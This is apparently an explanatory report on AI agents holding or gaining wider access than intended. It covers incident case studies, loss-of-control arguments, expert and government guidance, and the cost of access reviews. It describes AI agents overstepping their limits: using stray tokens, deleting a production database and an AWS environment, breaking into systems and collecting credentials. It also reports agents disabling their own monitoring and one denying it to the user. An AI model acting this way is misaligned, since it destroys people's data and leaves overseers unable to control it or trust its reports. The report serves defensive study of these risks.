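Incident reports don't rely on managers' impressions of access, but they leave out everyone who had no incident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, or 28%. This may not be strong evidence against automatic approval, because 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The reports and the sessions come from different groups of users, but if automatic approval is about that common everywhere, it would appear in roughly a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference.

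## Incidents in which an agent's access was wider than intended

Since the start of 2026, companies have published several detailed accounts of incidents. These accounts can show how excess access leads to an incident, while surveys can only show that the two are linked. In most of the incidents, the agent was doing ordinary work and no attacker was involved.

### Tokens within an agent's reach

Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear why the agent had the token or what the token gave access to. Uploading it gave the agent no new permission, but anyone who could read the copy could then use the engineer's access to GitHub. Anthropic doesn't report any harm. It attributes this case and others in the log, including an attempt to restructure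 a live database, to an overeager model, meaning one that took initiative the user hadn't intended.

A proxy that adds the real token outside the sandbox would have prevented the upload, because the agent would have had only a placeholder to copy. A short-lived token would still have leaked, but it would soon have expired.

In another case adapted from the log, an agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task. It began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens instead of asking for access. The American Bazaar describes similar behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6, which used a GitHub token that wasn't its own and, in a separate case, a Slack token from its environment to reach systems that were off limits.

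Apparently nobody meant these tokens for the agent's task, but they expanded what the agent could do in practice because it could read them. The failed login also resembles the temporary error in Yang and colleagues' experiment, after which models switched to more powerful tools. Anthropic designed auto mode to block searches for spare tokens, but leaving none on the computer is safer still.

### A request for read-only billing access

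Anthropic has also published descriptions of three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account.

In this incident the agent was granting access rather than using it. Anthropic doesn't say who would have received the role, or whether the session's credentials allowed the agent to assign it. If they did, the agent held a control privilege, and a request to look at bills could have given someone the power to change or delete anything in the account. Wei and Xiong's rule that a delegated grant must not exceed the grant it comes from might not have helped, since an administrator who grants administrator access obeys the rule. A limit on the roles the agent could assign would have worked, without relying on a model to notice the mismatch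 between the request and the role.

The second block came when Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the same report to an internal drive had failed. The third came during a long session, when Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. After each block, Claude either found a safer way to continue or checked with the user. Anthropic published these examples when it announced auto mode as the default, so it naturally picked cases in which the reviewer worked.

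### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

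Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the token gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway offered narrower kinds of token, but not all of them would have prevented the deletion.

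| Kind of Railway token | What it opens | Would it have blocked the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Every workspace the user belongs to | No |
| Workspace | One workspace | No, if the live database was in that workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it | Only if it excluded the live database |
| OAuth | The permissions the user approves | Yes, if deletion wasn't among them |

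A token for managing a live service's web addresses needs access to the production environment, so even a project token would probably have allowed the deletion. Crane wants Railway to let customers limit tokens by operation, which would keep a token meant for managing web addresses from allowing deletions like this one. Abdelwahab mentions such fine-grained permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps.

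The agent's instructions warned it against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but nothing enforced that instruction. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane believed that the newer backups had been deleted with the database, because Railway stored them in the same volume. But Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and on 27 April Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. The lasting loss was therefore probably small,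 but the firms still went through days of emergency work.

If the token's lease had ended with the work on web addresses, the agent would have had only an expired token. A vault alone might not have prevented the request. It would have kept the token out of the file, but the same request would have gone through if someone had attached the vault to the session with Railway as an allowed host. A budget measured by the minute would have done little to limit an action that took nine seconds.

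Railway's main fix was to delay volume deletions requested through its API, the interface for programs, by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Deletions from the dashboard already had this delay, but API requests had deleted volumes immediately. An agent's mistaken deletion can now be reversed within that time, whichever token the agent finds. Crane would go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message.

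### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the outage happened in mid-December 2025 and lasted 13 hours, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The agent reportedly decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", a phrase TechTarget also quotes from the newspaper.

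Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customers had contacted it about the problem and that the newspaper's claim of a second outage was false. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. It added that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting.

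The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The agent was able to delete the environment because its role was broad, and it decided to do so. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Any tool with that role would have had the permission, but most tools delete an environment only when a person tells them to. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without using the extra permissions, whereas an agent may consider deletion a reasonable way to fix a fault.

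Amazon hasn't explained how the role became so broad, or said whether Kiro requested authorization or the engineer had turned off the default requests. If the engineer approved a request, it was one of the many approvals that people give without much thought. If the requests were off, Kiro acted under a saved setting, without the engineer deciding on that particular action.

A narrower role would have prevented the deletion in either case. Amazon instead mentions "numerous safeguards" but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's role once and agents then use it for months, the review is another decision made long before the agents act. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's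 management had set a target of 80% weekly use, so many agents may be working under such roles.

### Access that agents acquired for themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud during cybersecurity tests. They could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In a separate test on the same day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that the agents appeared to be trying to cheat on tests and move around more freely.

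The agents got this access by breaking through controls. It wasn't granted automatically, since no vault, rule or reviewer had approved it. A lower budget or a stricter approval policy would have made little difference, because the agents weren't asking for access. Stronger isolation or a faster response might have stopped them. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue.

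The leftover signing key still matters for vaults because it let the second model benefit from earlier agents' activity without repeating all of it. A signing key is also more dangerous than an ordinary token, because its holder can make new credentials that other systems accept as genuine. The same problem could follow a legitimate grant if an agent leaves a key in a log file, where the next agent can find it after the lease has ended. The team would therefore have to replace every key the agent might have copied and clear its working environment.

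In a security exercise at Anthropic in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a configuration error prevented it from stopping. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, it then got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found, and kept collecting credentials until its token budget ran out. That budget capped how much text the model could process, and so how long it could work, but did not limit the access it could gain.

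### Instructions that agents read as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes how each agent considered leaving the monitor alone and then found a reason not to.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack and told it not to post there while searching. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that this rule didn't cover automatic security alerts. It then changed its mind and had a subagent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received its warnings.

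In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a reference program without changing the existing tools. Another agent had already told the first agent never to disable the monitor. When the first agent handed the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both it and the subagent took that as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked the first agent directly, it denied having removed the monitor.

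Neither agent needed a new permission, because each could already change the software that its monitoring depended on. Somebody had presumably given them that access for ordinary coding, but a supervised agent that can edit its own monitoring is close to being able to control its own supervision. The agents came to believe they were allowed to do more while their technical access stayed the same, so a vault that checked only credentials would not have detected the problem.

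The second case also shows how a restriction can weaken during delegation. Wei and Xiong's checkpoint can compare a subagent's permissions with those of its parent, but this restriction was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's auto mode reviews the instructions when one agent passes work to another, because the reviewer monitoring the subagent would otherwise treat them as if a user had written them. It is unknown whether that check would detect a change from "never" to "as appropriate".

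The known harm was a loss of oversight. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically. The company had also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring switched off. It still monitored those agents, but not what they had launched.

OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer to look for attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any workload that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements. The shutdowns should be more reliable, because they don't require a reviewer to recognise the attempt. Keeping the monitor's settings where the agents can't change them would also have prevented both cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence but acknowledges having no satisfying explanation.

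### Why the cases don't give a rate

In the PocketOS incident, an agent found a forgotten token and used it to delete a live database. The incident can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents had access to a similar token and didn't use it.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more incidents only because it publishes more, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where METR picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Companies supplied the remaining two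 anonymously. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never noticed.

Companies have overlooked serious cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents it rated as critical until months after they happened. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. It missed the January case and found it only while preparing transcripts for METR. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, so even an honest count from one company may not be comparable with another's.

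A few of the available figures are rates. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that auto mode blocked. But some of those blocks were probably false alarms, and the figure leaves out any dangerous actions that auto mode allowed. To estimate how often excess access causes harm, researchers would have to examine a random sample of all sessions, including those in which nobody noticed a problem.

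### Whether a vault has widened access by itself

None of these cases is known to have begun with a vault automatically widening an agent's access. The AWS outage comes closest. The agent's role was a standing permission that covered more than Amazon expected, and it let the agent act without anyone deciding whether it should be able to delete that environment. But Amazon doesn't mention a vault or suggest that the role grew automatically.

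This is only weak evidence that automatic grants are safe. HashiCorp's agent features became generally available in September 2026, after most of these incidents. Excess access from a vault could also be hard to recognise afterwards. If the agent that listed products for Bob in HashiCorp's example had used its unneeded write access to delete them, Vault's log would have shown an authorized request for a credential. An investigator might well have blamed the agent's judgement or a misconfigured role without asking why the vault had supplied that access.

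## Expert guidance on widening an agent's access and the risk of losing control

The incidents so far have cost companies data, time and some oversight of their own agents. Some researchers worry about loss of control, a much worse outcome in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of failure:

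- A deviation does limited harm, and people can stop it cheaply. One of their examples is an AI system that deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade it to change the code.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

The PocketOS deletion would be a deviation on this scale. Stix and colleagues found 12 published scenarios concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. Eight involved bounded loss of control and four involved strict loss of control.

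### From growing access to catastrophe

The argument that growing access could lead to such an outcome has four premises:

1. Companies give agents wide access that can be renewed indefinitely.
2. Some agents pursue goals their owners did not intend.
3. An agent that can reach permissions and infrastructure is harder to correct.
4. Companies run many copies of an agent, which multiplies the effect.

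There is good evidence that agents get wide, renewable access. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had saved an allow-rule for shell commands, and a vault with a refresh token can keep an agent logged in for months. AI companies also use agents heavily in their own research and, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), acknowledge running tens of thousands of them internally at any given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, including limits on permissions.

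But wide access at a firm that makes car rental software can't cause a global catastrophe, so the argument also depends on agents having wide access to something far more dangerous. Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as the settings to worry about.

The evidence on unintended goals is mixed. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) cites studies in which frontier models schemed, sabotaged human control or hid their abilities during evaluations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites tests in simulated computer systems and on long tasks, in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. But in the drift experiments and most known incidents, agents went too far while trying to complete the user's task. That can do serious damage, but such an agent has less reason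 to resist correction than one with a lasting goal of its own.

The third premise follows almost directly from what control privileges are. An agent that can create credentials may still have others after its owner revokes one. Suppose the owner has a 95% chance of finding and revoking each credential, independently of the rest. The chance of revoking all of them is 60% with ten credentials and 8% with 50. Correction becomes harder but not impossible, because outside companies could still block the agent from their services.

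Running many copies of an agent multiplies the harm from a shared fault if the copies can reach the same systems. It also gives people more chances to notice the fault. If one run in 1,000 goes visibly wrong, a company with 10,000 runs a day will see about ten failures daily and can investigate. People lose this advantage if the fault stays hidden until many agents meet the same rare condition.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* concludes that the first real cases of bounded loss of control occurred in 2026, all in companies' internal deployments. It defines bounded loss of control by an event's potential to significantly affect homeland security. The company incidents described earlier did little reported damage, so whether they fit this definition depends on what they could have led to.

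### Whether a catastrophe would come eventually

Beyond the four premises, Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push society into a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, they consider it highly likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point.

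Whether a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2%. Catastrophe therefore becomes nearly certain only if safeguards don't keep improving fast enough.

Many malfunctions would also be unlikely to trigger a loss of control. Stix and colleagues give the example of older GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated, very rare string. A fault like that is more likely to make an agent useless than to make it seize more access. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is, and the four premises show only that catastrophe is possible.

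### Limiting an agent's surroundings

Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system cause loss of control, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore propose limiting three things outside the model:

- The deployment context is the system's task together with the place where it works. A military system that only transcribes archive documents is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets.
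- Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access.
- Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take with them.

An agent that can open a social media site but isn't authorized to post there has the affordance without the permission. Vaults mainly control permissions, although a proxy's list of allowed hosts also limits affordances.

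For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs it and then listing everything it makes possible. Their example is access to credential management in the cloud, which could let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. This exercise would have been useful at PocketOS, where the founder didn't know that a token for managing web addresses could also delete volumes. Stix and colleagues would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

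One objection is that a capable enough agent would find access that no vault had granted. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials. OpenAI's agents did much the same in July 2026. Stix and colleagues also concede that future systems might get around the limits placed on them or persuade people to lift them.

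Limits can still slow an agent down and produce evidence. An agent with administrator access can misuse it without doing anything unusual, but an agent with narrow access has to break in first. If the break-in takes five steps and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one alarm is 67%. An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's on-call staff let their test continue after one. Limits are also weaker against persuasion, because an agent that talks its owner into granting more access doesn't trip any alarm. So it matters a great deal who can widen an agent's access and what they have to check first.

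### Who may widen the baseline

**Only an owner should promote an agent, and only after review.** An agent that can influence its own promotion has some control over its own limits. The baseline from Parkinson and colleagues avoids this by leaving the decision to an owner. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* extends the case to agents that change after approval. Suppose an owner lets a coding agent diagnose a failed test, and the agent saves untrusted tool output as a rule for future work. Its permissions are the same, but the owner never evaluated an agent that follows that rule.

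The proposed remedy keeps the usual fixed limit on access and also has each grant list the changes under which it stays valid, such as a minor software update. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent requests nothing new. For example, moving from testing code to publishing it could suspend the grant, because the consequences are different even though the agent is the same.

This would work well if owners reviewed requests carefully, but the approval studies suggest that many won't when requests are frequent. Nobody has yet measured how often harmless changes would suspend a grant. The ceiling would also have to be low enough to offer meaningful protection without interrupting useful work.

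A fixed scheme for promoting agents on their record applies the same standard to every agent, regardless of an owner's mood or workload. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* applies its promotion standard to any change that would permit even one consequential request the agent couldn't make before, such as raising a spending limit or removing an approval step. The scheme may require a minimum observation period, stress tests, evidence from several sources, no critical violations and human approval. Expired or contradicted evidence doesn't count. Demotion can be faster than promotion, with a waiting period to keep the agent from repeatedly moving up and down.

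The rule for turning a record into access is harder to justify. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a score from an agent's trust T, stability S and risk R, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

An agent with maximum risk but perfect trust and stability scores 0.60, while an agent with no risk and 0.7 for both trust and stability scores 0.56. The score alone would therefore rank the riskiest possible agent higher. The weights are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes, and the simulation's six levels of authority are not tied to actual permissions.

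A good record can also mislead, since an agent that completes 100 tasks without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that access rights last only while the agent continues to meet the required measures of trust, so an agent whose record gets worse would lose its access.

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI should aim for agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees", though they say this isn't possible today. They support automated review as a step toward that goal, partly because frequent prompts encourage users to approve requests carelessly and set broad rules. Users have less reason to do either when a reviewer handles most requests. The reviewer also has no task to finish, so it doesn't have the agent's incentive to work around limits. On one difficult monitoring test, it would have rejected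 at least one action in 96.1% of the runs it was supposed to catch.

However, Trębacz and colleagues don't regard their reviewer as protection against scheming. A model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless or act only inside the sandbox.

Employee access is also a questionable benchmark for agents. Companies already give employees far more access than they use, and employees work slowly enough for colleagues to notice many problems. Giving employee-level permissions to 10,000 copies of an agent carries a different risk from hiring another engineer, especially if all the copies share a fault.

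The three approaches can work together if each covers a different decision. An owner could set the ceiling on an agent's access and decide on any control privileges, the agent's record could determine how much access it gets below that ceiling, and an automated reviewer could judge individual actions. OpenAI's aim conflicts with this arrangement only if it eventually rules out any ceiling lower than an employee's.

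### What official and expert bodies advise

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also recommend widening access in phases and rolling it back after failures. Organisations can follow all of this advice if they give agents more freedom only within low-risk work, but the agencies don't define where low risk ends.

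In one of their scenarios, an agent handles purchasing. To reduce friction, a company gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker later compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

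The agencies' most useful rule for vaults is that agents must not change their own privileges. Agents also should not delegate privileges without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

Singapore hosted an international scientific meeting on AI safety in the same month, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the resulting consensus. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents draws on input from leading developers, so it partly reflects what those companies already do. The report advises developers to give an agent permissions for its current task instead of attaching them permanently to its identity. It advises organisations that deploy agents to require a new authorization for anything outside that scope. It also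 recommends checking each tool call before it runs and limiting the rate of calls. The rate limit serves as an alarm, since a sudden burst of calls may mean that an agent is trying to gain more access. The report partly supports promotion by record, because it would relax human approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommends similar checks and rate limits, as well as detecting attempts to get around least privilege. In its 2026 list of risks for agents, it also recommends setting a cap in advance on how much damage one failure can do. This cap resembles a ceiling, though a company still has to choose it.

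NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it released a draft concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still collecting comments and doesn't yet offer finished guidelines. (It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI".)

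In a more specific blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo agree with Microsoft that each agent should have its own identity, which they would link to the person or system operating the agent. They also recommend binding tokens to their holder. With a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the holder must prove that it has a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

### Which advice is binding or testable

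None of this advice legally binds a company that connects a coding agent to a vault. The cyber agencies describe their guidance as general, and the Singapore report acknowledges that least privilege isn't yet an enforceable regulation. Some laws cover related matters. The EU's AI Act requires automatic event logging and a way for a person to interrupt the system, but only for systems it defines as high-risk. California's Senate Bill 53, as Stix and colleagues note, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier AI developers must deal with. Neither requirement limits the credentials an ordinary agent may hold.

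Advice can still be useful without legal force if a company can check whether it is following it.

| Advice | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Agents must not change their own privileges | Have the agent try to edit its own policy |
| Every delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants | Pick delegations at random and count those missing either |
| The system refuses agents and keys that are not in the registry | Present an unregistered key |
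| Actions outside the task need a new authorization | Request one and see whether it goes ahead |
| Agents hold the minimum necessary access | Remove a permission and see which tasks fail |
| Agents do only low-risk tasks | No test until somebody defines low risk |

The first four tests have clear results, and a team could run them after every software update. The fifth takes longer and can mislead, because a permission that no recent task needed may still be necessary in an emergency.

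### The work of overseeing access

In an access review, a person checks each of an agent's permissions and decides which to keep. Suppose a company has 200 agents with 20 permissions each. At two minutes per permission, one review takes 133 hours, or more than three weeks of one person's time. If the agents leased most of their access and kept only three permanent permissions each, the review would take 20 hours. Leases therefore make careful reviews more practical, as well as shortening access. The cyber agencies also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. Software can do most of that comparison, but a person has to find out why an unlisted agent exists.

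A named owner gives reviewers someone to ask, but keeping the name current takes continuing work. If 15% of owners change jobs each year, about 30 of the 200 agents will need a new owner annually, and each new owner has to learn what the agent does. Without that handover, the registry lists a person who can't explain why the agent needs its access.

Separation of duties means that no person or agent can complete a sensitive process alone. For example, the developer who requests wider access for an agent can't also approve it. Each request takes a second person's time, and a company with only one administrator can't use this safeguard. The cyber agencies apply the same idea to AI agents by separating those that read from those that act. They suggest that several agents approve when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high.

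Separate agents may make the same mistakes, though. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they run on the same model and make exactly the same errors. Splitting the build agent into one agent that reads and another that writes also has limits, because an instruction injected in an issue can reach the writing agent through the reading agent's summary.

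Logs let people reconstruct what happened, provided the agent can't alter them. The cyber agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They also warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, a person who checks 100 at random each day will find a harmful one only about once every ten days. Permission changes are much rarer, so a reviewer could read every one and sample the other actions.
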